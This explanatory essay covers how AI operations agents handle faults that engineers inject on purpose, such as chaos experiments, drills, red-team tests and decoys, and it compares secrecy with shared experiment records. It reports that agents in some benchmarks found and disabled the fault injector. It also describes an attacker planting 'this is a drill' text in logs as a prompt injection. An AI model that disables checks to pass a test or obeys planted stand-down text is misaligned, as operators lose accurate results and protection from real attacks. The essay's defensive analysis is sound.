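# How AI operations agents should handle faults that engineers inject on purpose

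## Deliberate faults and the AI agents that respond to them

Companies that run large software systems sometimes break them on purpose. Engineers slow a connection, switch off a server or pay outsiders to attack the network, to find weaknesses at a time they choose. A sanctioned fault is a fault, attack or weakness that someone creates on purpose, within stated limits, and with permission from the affected system's owner. Until recently, human engineers did nearly all the work of noticing and repairing these faults. Operations agents now do some of it. They are AI systems that monitor running software, diagnose faults or attacks, and can repair, contain or escalate them.

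Injecting faults on purpose can conflict with using AI agents to repair faults. An operations agent works from telemetry (the logs, metrics and request traces that show a system's state), where a connection that an engineer has deliberately slowed looks like any other slow connection. If the agent repairs it, the engineers lose their exercise, but an agent that has learned to leave exercises alone may also ignore a real failure, or a real intruder who has called the break-in a drill. Most of the customs around deliberate faults date from a time when only people responded to them, and it isn't obvious which of them still work when an agent responds.

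### Kinds of deliberate fault

A chaos experiment is a controlled fault that engineers inject into a running system to test a stated prediction about how the system will respond. In *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering*, Google engineer Niño (2026) plans one for a bank's AI chat assistant. It would add a 5-second delay to outgoing calls to the bank's own systems, send many requests at once, and test whether the service stays available. Niño is concerned about an accident in which the software between the assistant and the bank times out, the assistant tries to commit the transaction anyway, and the two sides end up with different records.

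Niño's method keeps such tests in a pre-production environment, but some firms run them on live systems. Siqueira and Marques (2026), in *Executing Chaos Engineering in Production at a Critical Financial Institution*, describe doing so at the bank Bradesco, where the systems process thousands of transactions per second. They report that the average time to detect a fault fell by 73% and that ten hidden vulnerabilities came to light. (These are the bank's own figures, for a human-run programme that also brought in automation and new metrics, so the injected faults can't take all the credit.)

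A chaos experiment usually lasts minutes, and the engineers on call often know about it, as do those who started it. An agent that restarts the service to fix the fault ends the experiment. It can also mislead the engineers, who see the service recover and conclude that the software recovered on its own.

A disaster drill tests the staff as well as the software. In Google's programme, DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), a group of engineers plans real and fictitious outages across the company. According to Niño, they may change the configuration of a live service, start a service with known bugs, or take away the people who would know what to do. Only the planners know the script, and a drill can run for hours or days. If an AI agent quickly repairs the fault, the staff lose the practice, and nobody learns whether they could have repaired it by hand.

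Another kind of deliberate fault is the red-team exercise, an authorized simulated attack that tests an organization's defenses. Suppose an online shop hires testers who trick a clerk out of a password and spend three weeks working their way towards the customer database. The defenders don't know about the exercise, but a small control team does and can stop it or intercept escalations. An agent that locks the stolen account doesn't spoil the exercise, because the defenders are supposed to catch intruders. It does damage if it goes further and takes the shop offline or has someone call the police. It could also close every hole at the first trace of the testers, which would prevent the shop from learning how far they would have got.

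In a canary release, the shop sends a small share of its traffic, say 2%, to a new software version so that any failures show early and do little harm. This is less clearly a deliberate fault than the other cases, because the shop accepts the risk of failure on purpose but doesn't want the version to fail. The release team knows about the canary, which runs for hours or days until the team extends the new version to everybody or withdraws it. If an agent sees the new servers run short of memory and gives them more, it hides the defect the shop was looking for, and the defect then reaches every customer.

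A decoy is a fake or deliberately weak server, file or credential that defenders set up so that any use of it reveals an intruder. For example, a shop might leave a storage account open to the internet with a file of invented card numbers inside. A decoy can stay in place for years with no end date, and perhaps three people on the security team know what it is. Microsoft lists hardening security settings across dozens of storage accounts among the jobs for its operations agent. An agent doing that job would close the open account, and the decoy would no longer catch intruders.

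### What the agents do, and what they may do

An operations agent observes telemetry, diagnoses the cause of a problem, acts on it, and escalates to people whatever it cannot or is not allowed to resolve alone. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping software running) follows this loop but also checks its permissions before acting and verifies the fix afterwards.

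In Microsoft's worked example, an alert about high memory use arrives at 3:47 a.m. The agent acknowledges it, finds memory at 94% and climbing since 1:30, finds no recent deployment, and recalls that a restart fixed a similar problem in January. It proposes a restart, a person approves, and memory drops to 42%. These steps are sensible, but the agent never checks for a planned experiment. If engineers had been filling the memory on purpose, the restart would have ended their experiment.

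According to its documentation, Azure SRE Agent can run almost any command that a person could type into Azure's command-line tool, within the permissions that the customer grants. It starts with read access only, and Microsoft blocks deletions and all commands to the vault that holds secret keys. In Review mode, the agent proposes infrastructure changes and waits for a person to approve them. In Autonomous mode, it makes the changes and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but incident response plans default to Autonomous, even though Review is the agent-wide fallback. If a team grants write permissions and keeps the plan's default, the agent will make repairs without waiting for approval.

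Amazon Web Services (AWS) is stricter about approval. Its Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent, starts investigating by itself when an incident ticket comes in. According to AWS, it then proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it, and runs nothing until a person approves. These features are new. AWS's *Document history* (2026) dates the page on "directed actions", the operations a person asks the agent to carry out, to 25 August 2026, and the pages on repair plans that run in stages to 2 December.

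That approval can allow a wide range of actions, though. AWS's ready-made policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), permits everything except nine families of identity and account services, where it permits only a few lookups. Fault Injection Service, AWS's product for running chaos experiments, is not among the nine. AWS calls the agent's role a "ceiling" rather than a standing grant, as Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* quotes, but under this policy an agent could still stop a colleague's experiment after one hasty approval. AWS adds its own guardrails, which may or may not prevent this.

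Neither product is typical of the market. In *How AI Is Actually Changing SRE Tools, Part 2*, Machupalli (2026) writes that most dedicated AI agents for this work are read-only by default, and advises against automatic repair of anything a team hasn't tested extensively.

### AI that does the breaking

AI systems now design and run chaos experiments too. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes ChaosEater, a system in which large language models carry out the entire experiment cycle for applications on Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running software across many machines. The models read the application's configuration files, choose measurable signs of normal behavior, and write a short test script for each (one counts the running copies of a service every second). They then generate a failure scenario, such as a cyberattack or a Black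 Friday rush, and turn it into specific faults. A conventional tool injects the faults while the scripts run. If any script fails, one model analyzes the cause, another rewrites the configuration, and the experiment repeats until every script passes.

Kikuta and colleagues tested ChaosEater on two applications in which they had planted a weakness. The first was a small web server with a setting that kept it from restarting after a crash. The second was Sock Shop, a demonstration shop with 29 configuration files, which ran only one copy of its front end. ChaosEater repaired the web server in all five runs and the shop in four of five. A cycle cost $0.21 and took 11 minutes for the web server, compared with $0.84 and 25 minutes for the shop. Both weaknesses were planted and fairly easy, so the results are weak evidence that ChaosEater can find unknown ones. But it used an August 2024 version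 of GPT-4o, and current systems can probably do a good deal better. ChaosEater's makers restrict it to development environments for security reasons.

ChaosEater repairs what it broke within its own cycle, so it doesn't have to determine who caused a fault, but an operations agent from another vendor monitoring the same machines would. Products that could create this situation are already on sale, sometimes from the same vendor. InfoQ (2026) reported in April that AWS had made its operations agent generally available and, in a separate announcement, had done the same for an AI agent that performs penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a customer's own software. AWS (2026) also publishes reusable skills that let AI coding assistants work with Fault Injection Service.

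Agents that inject faults may also skip the announcement that people rely on. *Chaos Testing When Your Testers Are Agents* (Bukchin, 2026) describes the human custom on a shared test system, which is to tell everyone, keep to a time window, and put things back afterward. Bukchin's company sells a tool that attaches a fault to the outgoing connections of one process, so that nobody needs to approve it and twenty agents can test at once. In a demonstration with two AI agents working against the same deployment, a three-second delay raised one agent's response time from 0.185 to 3.014 seconds and did not slow the other. When faults are this well isolated, an operations agent watching the shared service doesn't see them and so can't mistake them for real ones. Skipping the announcement would be much riskier with a tool that breaks the service for everybody.

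### How common this is

Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) gives the best recent figures, from a survey of 418 people in reliability jobs in July and August 2025. Of their organizations, 17% ran chaos or resilience experiments in production regularly and 35% did so occasionally. Another 14% had run them only in the past, and 34% never had. Tolerance for planned failure in production was very low at 19% of the organizations, low at 26%, and high at 13%.

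In the same survey, 18% said their organization had already implemented AI agents and 38% planned to within twelve months. The question covered all kinds of agents, so the share that were operations agents is unknown. If running experiments and having agents were unrelated, about one organization in eleven would have had both in mid-2025, rising to nearly three in ten if the plans came true. This is a rough guess based on a monitoring vendor's survey of mostly North American respondents, but having both is probably no longer rare.

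### Four outcomes on a Tuesday afternoon

The shop's engineers run a chaos experiment. On Tuesday from 14:00 to 14:20, they add 300 milliseconds of delay to 5% of the shop's calls to its payment service, and they predict that customers will keep paying without trouble. They set a stop condition, which is a measured limit, such as an error rate, at which an exercise must end. They may also write an experiment record, a machine-readable entry stating the exercise's target, fault type, size, start, end, owner and stop conditions. Averaged over all calls, the added delay is only 15 milliseconds, which could be mistaken for noise, but an agent that watches the slowest calls will probably detect the 300-millisecond delay.

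The agent can treat a fault as sanctioned or as real. If it judges the fault to be sanctioned, it stands down, meaning that it keeps watching the fault but does not repair or escalate it.

| | Agent treats it as sanctioned | Agent treats it as real |
|---|---|---|
| **The fault is sanctioned** | The experiment runs until 14:20 and the engineers get their answer. | The agent restarts a service, reroutes payments or wakes someone up. The experiment is lost. |
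| **The fault is real** | Customers can't pay, or an intruder keeps working, until somebody else notices. | The agent repairs the fault or calls for help, as it should. |

Mistaking a real fault for an experiment usually does more harm than mistaking an experiment for a real fault. Engineers can usually rerun a lost experiment, whereas an outage or break-in does more damage the longer the agent ignores it. This favours treating doubtful faults as real, but the harm from needless repairs is not always small. At a company that experiments every day, an agent that undoes every experiment effectively ends the programme. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the same problem between agents, where one cannot reliably tell whether another's action was deliberate or a mistake, and causes chaos if it reverses a deliberate one. Repairs also disturb the system. People check whether a system can absorb a chaos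 experiment before starting one, but VentureBeat's *AI agents are quietly generating chaos engineering failures enterprises don't track yet* warns that an autonomous repair agent restarts and reroutes without anyone making that check.

The table also simplifies real incidents. The payment provider could have a genuine outage at 14:10, in the middle of the experiment. Or the injected delay could push errors past the stop condition. From then on, the fault would be outside its stated limits and no longer authorized, even though the engineers caused it.

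### Investigating, repairing and escalating

The agent has to decide whether to investigate, whether to repair, and whether to escalate, and people often treat these as one decision. On Tuesday it could read the payment logs without harming anything, but rerouting payments would end the experiment. Messaging the engineer who owns the experiment would take a few seconds of that person's time, while calling the whole on-call team could lead them to make a repair that also ends the experiment.

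Current products already separate these decisions, though not with exercises in mind. Azure SRE Agent runs read commands without approval in either mode. According to Microsoft, its Approve and Deny buttons cover infrastructure changes, but the agent sends emails and Teams posts without approval, based on its own reasoning and the instructions in its response plan. A team that relies on Review mode to protect its experiment therefore blocks the repair, but the agent can still send a false alarm. AWS has a separate control for escalation. Since November 2026, its customers have been able to set notification policies that filter what reaches Slack or PagerDuty, and AWS lists priority and source among the filters.

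An agent also needs a reason to stop responding to a fault, and an unverified statement that "this is a drill" is a weak one because an attacker can write it too. The statement might even be a prompt injection, which is text planted in data that an AI agent reads, such as a log file, so that the agent will take it as an instruction. A separate-channel check guards against this by confirming a claim through a route that the person making it does not control, such as by calling the number in the staff directory instead of the one in the message.

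Operators of such systems could take one of four approaches. They could tell the agent nothing about drills, so that each drill tests how it would respond in an emergency. They could give it a shared record of experiments, so that it knows, for example, to leave Tuesday's injected delay alone until 14:20. They could have it accept only authorization that it can verify and treat every other fault as real. Or they could rely less on what the agent knows and limit what it can do while it is unsure, so that mistaking a drill for a real fault, or the reverse, does little damage.

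## The case for not telling the agent about a drill

An operator can choose not to tell the agent about a drill, so that it responds to a red-team exercise or an injected delay as it would to a real fault. Many organizations treat their human responders this way because the response is part of what they are testing, and a responder who knows about the test is likely to respond differently.

Secrecy also makes it less likely that the agent will ignore a real emergency. An agent that expects no drills has little reason to dismiss a break-in as one. If the payment provider really fails at 14:10 on Tuesday, in the middle of the online shop's experiment, the agent will try to deal with it. An attacker who plants the words "this is a drill" in a log file gains less too, because the agent has no instruction to stand down for drills. (The trick could still work sometimes. A language model knows what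 a drill is and might believe the message anyway.)

### Why organizations surprise their own staff

Netflix's Chaos Monkey tool switches off randomly chosen virtual servers in the live service. Netflix (2011) compared it to puncturing your own tire in the driveway every Sunday afternoon to check that the spare is inflated and that you remember how to fit it. The tool ran in the middle of the business day with engineers standing by, so they could expect a failure but not know which server it would affect. According to a Netflix announcement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2012), it had terminated more than 65,000 servers in production and testing by mid-2012, and most of the time nobody noticed.

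Google's DiRT drills surprise people on a larger scale. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes one exercise that took down several data-center clusters, infrastructure hubs and offices without notice. In an earlier drill, the planners simulated an earthquake by shutting down a data center near Google's headquarters. Some teams moved their services onto their own workstations, but the planners had disconnected the headquarters too. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the call, but the line could hold only 40.

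In a DiRT drill, Google learned that almost nobody could find the plan. With a day's warning, people would probably have looked it up beforehand, and the drill wouldn't have revealed the problem. Staff can presumably still tell that it's an exercise once it is under way, because a storyteller narrates the disaster, which may be a zombie attack.

European financial regulators insist on more secrecy than that. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law, requires important banks, insurers and other financial firms to run threat-led penetration tests, which are red-team exercises that imitate the firm's most likely attackers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules. According to the regulation, security staff who knew about a test would probably be "more observant and alert" than usual, which would alter the outcome.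 This is an expectation about people, and the regulation cites no measurement of the size of the effect.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also starts its SILENTSHIELD assessments without notice (CISA, 2024). Testers secretly imitate a hostile state's hackers over a long period, then work openly with the defenders on the weaknesses and strengths they found.

It's hard to measure how much the surprise helps. Facebook staged two secret attacks on itself in less than a year. Help Net Security's *Facebook's in-house drills were crucial for smooth response to watering hole attack* reports that in one, the defenders were preparing to rebuild the company's entire domain when they learned it was a drill. Threatpost's *How Facebook Prepared to Be Hacked* describes a real attack that came soon after the second drill and looked a lot like it. The practice probably helped,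 but this is one company's experience with human defenders, and drills with advance warning might have prepared them just as well.

### How a control team keeps a blind test safe

A secret test on live systems can do real damage, partly because the defenders act as if the attack were real. The European Commission's regulation requires firms to assess the defenders' activity as a separate risk, since the defenders, like the testers, could interrupt critical services or corrupt data. The control team manages these risks. Its procedure comes mostly from TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for such tests and the basis for the Commission's rules.

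The firm first appoints a control team lead, who picks as small a team as possible. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) puts the team's members near the top of the chain for escalating security incidents, so that they hear of alarms before outsiders do. The testers then write a plan that sets out the attack scenarios, the targets, the methods they may not use and the people to contact if something goes wrong. The attack starts only when both the control team and the public authority overseeing the test have approved the plan.

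During the attack, the testers report to the control team at least once a week, and the ECB strongly recommends daily meetings as well. The testers also watch the defenders and tell the control team about possible detections. The control team needs its own way of learning what the defenders are doing, because its members usually don't belong to the defending team.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) treats escalation by the defenders as a key part of the test. It advises the control team to step in only when an escalation would harm the business or draw in outsiders who shouldn't be involved, such as when defenders shut down critical servers, report the incident to the financial supervisor or file a police report. The control team lead then pauses the test and deals with the escalation while disclosing as little as possible, so that the test can continue. A warning to customers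 would presumably call for the same response.

In August 2018, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) did not know that a contractor for the Michigan Democrats had built a fake login page for the party's voter database as a test. UPI (2018) reported that Phishing AI, an automated detector from the security firm Lookout, found the page on Monday night. The DNC contacted the FBI on Tuesday and did not say until Wednesday that the page was apparently a test. In *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*, Barrow (2018) reports that the DNC's security chief told the Associated Press that testers are supposed to notify the other relevant parties. People, rather than the detection software, decided to call the FBI.

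If the defenders detect the testers, the test can still continue. The control team proposes a way to continue in secret, which the authority's test managers must approve. If the defenders have locked the testers out, the control team can give the testers a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, and record it. As a last resort, the authority can let the defenders join the test knowingly. In one version, which the regulation calls "catch-and-release", the testers carry on after the defenders catch them. The lead can also suspend the test if it threatens data or critical services.

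After the attack phase, the lead tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers deliver their report within four weeks, and they and the defenders replay the attack together within ten weeks.

### What the rules require now

Only part of this procedure is law. According to a supervisory guide from the ECB (2025), DORA and its technical standards are binding and take precedence over TIBER-EU. DORA's article on these tests, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (European Union, 2022), requires designated firms to run one at least every three years. The Commission's regulation, in force since July 2025, applies by default to the most systemically important banks and to payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, among others. Authorities can exempt a firm if a test isn't justified.

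The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks. Only the control team, the management body, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the authority may know about the test. The control team must consult the test managers before it involves any defender. The ECB's guidance adds that a firm that improperly tells its defenders might not receive its attestation, the document confirming that the test met the requirements.

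The regulation's articles don't mention AI agents. They define the defenders, who don't know about the test, as staff and "any other party deemed relevant", and it isn't clear whether that includes an operations agent. Either way, a firm should probably not tell its agent about the test. Analysts can ask the agent what it knows, and if it answers "that's the red team", it reveals the test to people who aren't allowed to know about it. Even if the agent kept the secret, it could give the test away by ignoring an intruder it would normally report.

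These rules cover red-team exercises at designated financial firms, so they don't require anyone to keep a 20-minute chaos experiment secret from the software that responds to it.

### What changes when an agent responds

The Commission wants secrecy because people pay more attention when they expect something to happen. This may matter less for an agent that examines every alert in much the same way. But an agent that knows about a drill could change its behavior more than a person would, because its instructions might tell it to stand down. The test would then show almost nothing about how it handles an attack. Benchmark designers hide the fault injector from agents for a similar reason.

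The control team's procedure is harder to apply to an agent because it relies on people having time to intervene. The ECB expects the lead to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on the test during the attack phase, and each other member 8 to 16. The lead's backup should be available at all times, but someone still has to notice what the defenders are doing. An agent with broad permissions could shut down a critical server before anyone on the control team read the alert. It could also email the police, a supplier or a customer, and the control team couldn't take the message back. Microsoft's agent already sends emails without approval, even in Review mode.

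A technical hold could do part of the control team's job by keeping every message from the agent to anyone outside the company until a person releases it. The hold would have to be permanent, because one that appeared only during tests would reveal them. It would therefore also delay reports of real attacks. That delay seems acceptable if someone is always on duty to release messages, but less so at a small firm where nobody is awake at 3 a.m. Irreversible actions need separate limits, regardless of what the agent knows about drills.

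A fast response can also leave the later stages of an attack untested, as already happens with human defenders. In August 2026, CISA published the results of simultaneous red-team assessments at two organizations. At one of them, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, security staff isolated three infected workstations after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, which cut off the testers' access. IT staff then ran the testers' program on a chosen internal machine so the exercise could continue from there. According to Cyber Security News, "trusted agents", who here are people rather than AI agents, decided to let the testers back in.

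The testers went on to gain full control of that organization's domain, as they did at the other one, where the defenders never detected them. These results come from *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026). If CISA had stopped when the staff isolated the workstations, the faster organization would have had an excellent result without learning that an intruder who got past its staff could take over its whole domain.

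An operations agent might isolate the workstations within seconds, and it would do so again after the control team helps the testers back in. Human defenders can agree to let the testers carry on, but an agent that doesn't know about the drill will keep shutting the testers out for all 12 weeks. Eventually the control team has to exempt a machine from the agent's control or remove the agent's permission to isolate it. The team can do either without explaining why, although a sudden loss of permissions is a clue that a drill is under way.

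Someone also has to tell the agent afterwards that it was a drill, as the lead does with human defenders. An agent that draws on its memory of earlier incidents, as Microsoft's does, will remember each drill as a real failure if nobody corrects its records. After months of weekly drills, it might conclude that payment delays are common on Tuesdays and that rerouting fixes them.

A limited search found no published case in which automated repair spoiled an exercise. The closest was the CISA assessment, where the defenders were people. The lack of published cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare, since companies have little reason to publicize a failed drill and few agents have been allowed to make repairs for long.

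### When a fast repair is itself the result

Someone who favors blind exercises can reply that a fast repair doesn't spoil the test. If the agent fixes the fault in ten seconds, the organization has learned that its defenses work. This fits the purpose of Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which was meant to help engineers build automatic recovery so that a server could fail at 3 a.m. on a Sunday without anyone noticing. A larger version, Chaos Gorilla, simulated the loss of an entire Amazon availability zone to check that services rebalanced without manual intervention. If an AI agent is part of the recovery system, it belongs in the test, and telling it about the drill would distort the result.

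I think the reply is right when the test is about the whole system, including the agent.

A company that wants to know how long a server failure affects its customers should leave the agent running, not tell it about the drill, and time the recovery.

The reply fails when engineers are testing the software that the agent manages. Netflix's Latency Monkey adds artificial delays to see whether the services that depend on a slow one respond appropriately. If an agent removes the delay or routes around it, those services don't face it for long enough to show how they cope, and the engineers learn mostly that the agent is quick.

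Engineers need to know about the software because the agent won't always be available. In Google's simulated earthquake, the authentication systems failed in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of their workstations. A real outage could lock out an operations agent too. DiRT, Google's disaster recovery testing program, keeps key experts out of some drills to see how everyone else manages, and a company could likewise switch its agent off for some exercises. Those exercises wouldn't measure the agent's performance, because it would be absent rather than uninformed.

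Automated repairs also differ in how much evidence they leave. Netflix's 2011 post describes Doctor Monkey, which takes an unhealthy server out of service but gives the server's owners time to find the cause before terminating it. (Netflix said much of this family of tools was still an aspiration, so Doctor Monkey may not have worked this way in practice.) An agent that followed the same rule would still cut experiments short, but engineers could examine what had failed.

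The validity argument gives no reason to keep an agent uninformed about decoys or canary releases. Engineers don't leave a fake storage account open to see whether the operations agent will close it, and the release team wants to test the new version, not the agent's ability to keep it running.

### Tuesday's experiment with an uninformed agent

Suppose the shop's agent doesn't know about Tuesday's experiment and has permission to reroute payments. The engineers add the 300-millisecond delay at 14:00. At 14:03 the agent notices that the slowest payment calls have become slower, and at 14:04 it switches payments to a backup provider. Customers keep paying, as the engineers predicted, and a dashboard that counts only completed payments would seem to confirm the prediction. But the software ran with the delay for only four of the planned twenty minutes. It might have kept working for the other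 sixteen, or waiting requests might have piled up until the checkout failed at 14:12.

If the engineers wanted to know how quickly the shop as a whole responds, they now know, although they should also ask whether rerouting payments was justified when customers may not have noticed the delay. If they wanted to know whether the checkout tolerates a slow payment service, they have to repeat the experiment after removing the agent's permission to reroute. If a real outage happened during those twenty minutes, a person would have to reroute the payments. This probably adds little risk, because the engineers are watching the payments anyway.

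The agent might also email the payment provider at 14:03 to report a fault. The provider's engineers would then search for a problem that the shop had created. A short chaos experiment rarely justifies a full control team, but the shop could hold outgoing messages so that the engineer who owns the experiment can review the email and delete it before it is sent.

Not telling the agent works better for the shop's three-week red-team exercise. The agent locks the clerk's stolen account within a minute, and the control team records the detection. The team gives the testers a second account, which the agent also locks, and then prevents the agent from acting on a third. The shop learns how quickly its agent catches a stolen password and how far an intruder could get if the agent missed one.

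## The case for telling the agent through a shared record of experiments

If the shop's agent had known about Tuesday's experiment, it could have left the payment delay alone, and the engineers would have had twenty minutes of results instead of four. A company can keep its agent informed through a shared record of experiments. Every team that breaks something on purpose files an entry, and the agent checks the record before it repairs or escalates anything. It leaves matching faults alone and handles the rest as usual.

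This also spares the people on call, because the agent can message the experiment's owner instead of paging someone else.

A shared record can also keep the agent and the chaos tool from working against each other. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for operations agents, points out that chaos tools inject symptoms, such as dropped network packets, rather than defects, so the agent has nothing to repair and can only "mitigate" the fault by stopping the injector. In two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, the agent could find the injector running on the same system and disable it. A capable agent might do the same to an engineer's experiment, while a less capable one might keep restarting a payment service that the chaos tool is slowing down. The restarts could do more harm than the delay.

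Ordinary automation already gets into loops like this. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) describes an incident at a large gaming platform. Some servers crashed, and the rest became too busy to send the regular signals that showed they were running. The program managing the servers treated the missing signals as crashes, so it put the busy servers to sleep and woke idle ones. Servers went to sleep at once but took longer to wake, so those still running became busier and missed their signals too. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed ones had recovered. An AI agent and a chaos tool that keep reversing each other's work could produce something similar, though this incident involved no AI agent and no exercise.

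Nobody seems to have published a comparison of informed and uninformed agents during the same experiments, so the size of these benefits is a guess.

### What goes into the record

The record needs enough detail for the agent to distinguish the planned fault from a different one at the same time. Suppose the shop runs its software in a western and an eastern region and experiments only on the western one. Tuesday's entry might look like this:

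| Field | Tuesday's entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Calls to the payment service, western region only |
| Fault type | Added delay |
| Size | 300 milliseconds on 5% of calls |
| Start and end | 14:00 to 14:20 |
| Owner | The engineer running the experiment, with a phone number |
| Stop condition | More than 1% of payments fail in any one minute |
| Predicted effects | 5% of payment calls take about 300 milliseconds longer, failed payments don't rise, and everything is back to normal by 14:22 |
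| Current state | Planned, running, stopped or finished |

Recording the predicted effects takes little extra work, because a chaos experiment already starts from a prediction. AWS gives the example of predicting that shutting down a certain number of servers will increase retries by a certain percentage. Recording the experiment's current state matters because experiments can start late, stop early or not happen at all.

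Chaos tools already produce much of this information. If a team turns on logging, AWS's Fault Injection Service writes entries when an experiment starts, when the service has picked the targets, when each fault begins and ends, and when the experiment ends. The entries list the exact machines affected, which is useful when the service has picked one at random. They have no fields for an owner or a predicted effect, so the team must record those elsewhere.

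Logging is off by default. When it's on, entries reach AWS's monitoring service, CloudWatch, in less than a minute, but can take several minutes to reach its storage service, S3. The shop's uninformed agent rerouted payments four minutes into the experiment, so an agent that looked only in S3 might have found nothing and done the same. It's safer to file the record before the fault begins. Teams can schedule AWS experiments ahead of time, so the details can be available by then.

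Chaos Mesh, an open-source tool, stores each experiment as an object on the Kubernetes cluster where it runs. One sample object specifies a 10-millisecond delay for one pod (a group of containers) labelled "production". Chaos Mesh's *Inspect Results of Chaos Experiments* explains how to check whether the tool has injected the fault into every target and whether it has removed it from all of them. An agent that reads this status doesn't have to rely on the timetable. If the engineers start seven minutes late, the agent can tell that nobody has injected anything yet and that slow payments at 14:05 are a real problem. A Grafana plugin also lets people see Chaos Mesh events as annotations on dashboards.

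Checking a record of experiments would fit the way at least one product works. According to AWS, its operations agent starts an investigation by finding out what is affected and what changed, then tests several explanations against the evidence. A running experiment is a recent change and one more explanation to test.

### Why muting alerts isn't enough

Many teams already use maintenance windows, which are scheduled periods when they work on a system and suppress its alerts. In the monitoring system Prometheus, a team does this with a "silence". According to AWS's *PutAlertManagerSilences*, a silence has fields for a start, an end, a creator, a comment and "matchers", which select alerts by their labels. A team can narrow a silence to one alert, such as the one for slow payments, but a silence has no field for the size of the fault, so it would mute the alert for a 30-second delay as well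 as for a 300-millisecond one.

Silences are easy to make too broad. KodeKloud, a training site, warns that matching on a label like "production" can suppress many unrelated alerts and hide critical problems. Grafana's page for creating a silence lists the alerts it will affect, but only those firing at that moment, so a team that sets up a silence a day early may see an empty list.

The effect of a silence also depends on how an agent learns about faults. AWS's *Silencing alert notifications for Prometheus data sources* explains that a silence stops notifications but leaves the alert rules in place. An agent that starts work only when a notification arrives would miss a real outage during the silence. An agent that reads telemetry directly would still find the injected delay and might repair it. Neither agent has the information it needs to tell the injected delay from a real outage.

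### Marks inside requests and traces

A record describes the fault in general, but engineers can also mark the individual requests that it affects. Netflix has done this for years with FIT (Failure Injection Testing). FIT replaced cruder methods such as Latency Monkey, which affected every application that called the slowed service, whether or not the application's team wanted to take part (Andrus, Gopalani and Schmaus, 2014).

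*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains how the marks work. Suppose engineers want to know whether customers can still watch videos when the service that remembers their place in a film fails. They publish an event that gives the size of the experiment, the failure to inject and the groups of servers involved. Netflix's front-door server picks 1% of users and adds a header to each of their requests with an instruction to fail calls to that service. The header travels with the request from one service to the next. Shared code in each service checks the header before making a call and injects the failure if the call matches. Another 1% of users form a control group with no injected failure, and each group has its own small set of servers.

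Netflix built these marks to inject faults and count the results, not to inform an AI agent. But if the shop's telemetry kept such marks, its agent could separate the slow payment calls that were marked from those that weren't. The experiment didn't directly delay an unmarked call, but it may have done so indirectly. In one Netflix experiment, 900 milliseconds of added delay tied up all the threads available for a task, and the software began rejecting new work. Netflix's separate servers confine such damage to the users in the experiment, whereas on shared servers it would also affect ordinary customers.

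The approach takes a lot of engineering. Netflix's version depends on libraries built into its applications. Updating them everywhere can take many months, and each additional programming language needs its own set.

Engineers can also put the mark in a trace, the record of the steps a system took to handle one task. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for teams of AI agents that write software. The tool marks each affected step as having an injected fault and records the type of fault, the rule that triggered it and the action taken. The step keeps its usual place in the trace, so engineers can compare it with a normal run. An operations agent could presumably read the same labels, but the researchers didn't test that.

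The benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) instead logs each injected fault in a separate file, never in the trace that the fault detector reads, because the label would reveal the answer. A company may need to do both, labeling faults in routine chaos experiments and using a separate file when it tests the agent itself. A secret red-team exercise should stay out of any record that the agent or the defenders can read.

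### Matching a fault to the record

An experiment on the payment service doesn't explain everything that goes wrong with payments that afternoon. The agent could work through these steps before it stands down:

1. Find every record whose target is the affected service or something that service depends on.
2. Check that the experiment is running now, from the chaos tool's live status if possible.
3. Compare the type and size of the fault in the record with the telemetry.
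4. Attribute to the experiment only the effects that its engineers predicted.
5. Treat whatever remains as real.

At 14:06 on Tuesday, the western payment service is handling 200 calls a second, and about ten of them, or 5%, are 300 milliseconds slower than usual. The share of calls, the delay, the place and the time all match the recorded experiment, so the agent takes no action. At 14:09, it finds that 12% of payments in the eastern region are failing. Only the time matches, because the experiment is in another region, it adds delays rather than errors, and the engineers predicted no rise in failed payments. The agent should investigate the eastern failures as it would on any other day and continue to leave the western delay alone.

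Partial matches need some arithmetic. At 200 calls a second, the experiment should delay about 600 calls a minute. If the tool picks calls at random, chance alone will usually keep the count between roughly 550 and 650. If the agent counts 1,800, the record accounts for about 600 of them and some 1,200 are unexplained. (How much unexplained trouble should make the agent act depends on the cost of each kind of mistake.)

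The time and location of an injected fault are often not enough to tell which alerts it caused. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested operations agents on three demonstration applications, injecting around sixty overlapping faults in an hour. To score the agents, they matched alerts to faults by time, by location in the system and by which services each fault could affect. In the three applications, 39%, 76% and 47% of alerts matched more than one active fault. About six faults were active at once on average, far more than most companies would inject on purpose, so a company running one experiment would have fewer ambiguous alerts. Its agent would still need to know the type and size of the injected fault to tell a planned delay from an unplanned one in the same service.

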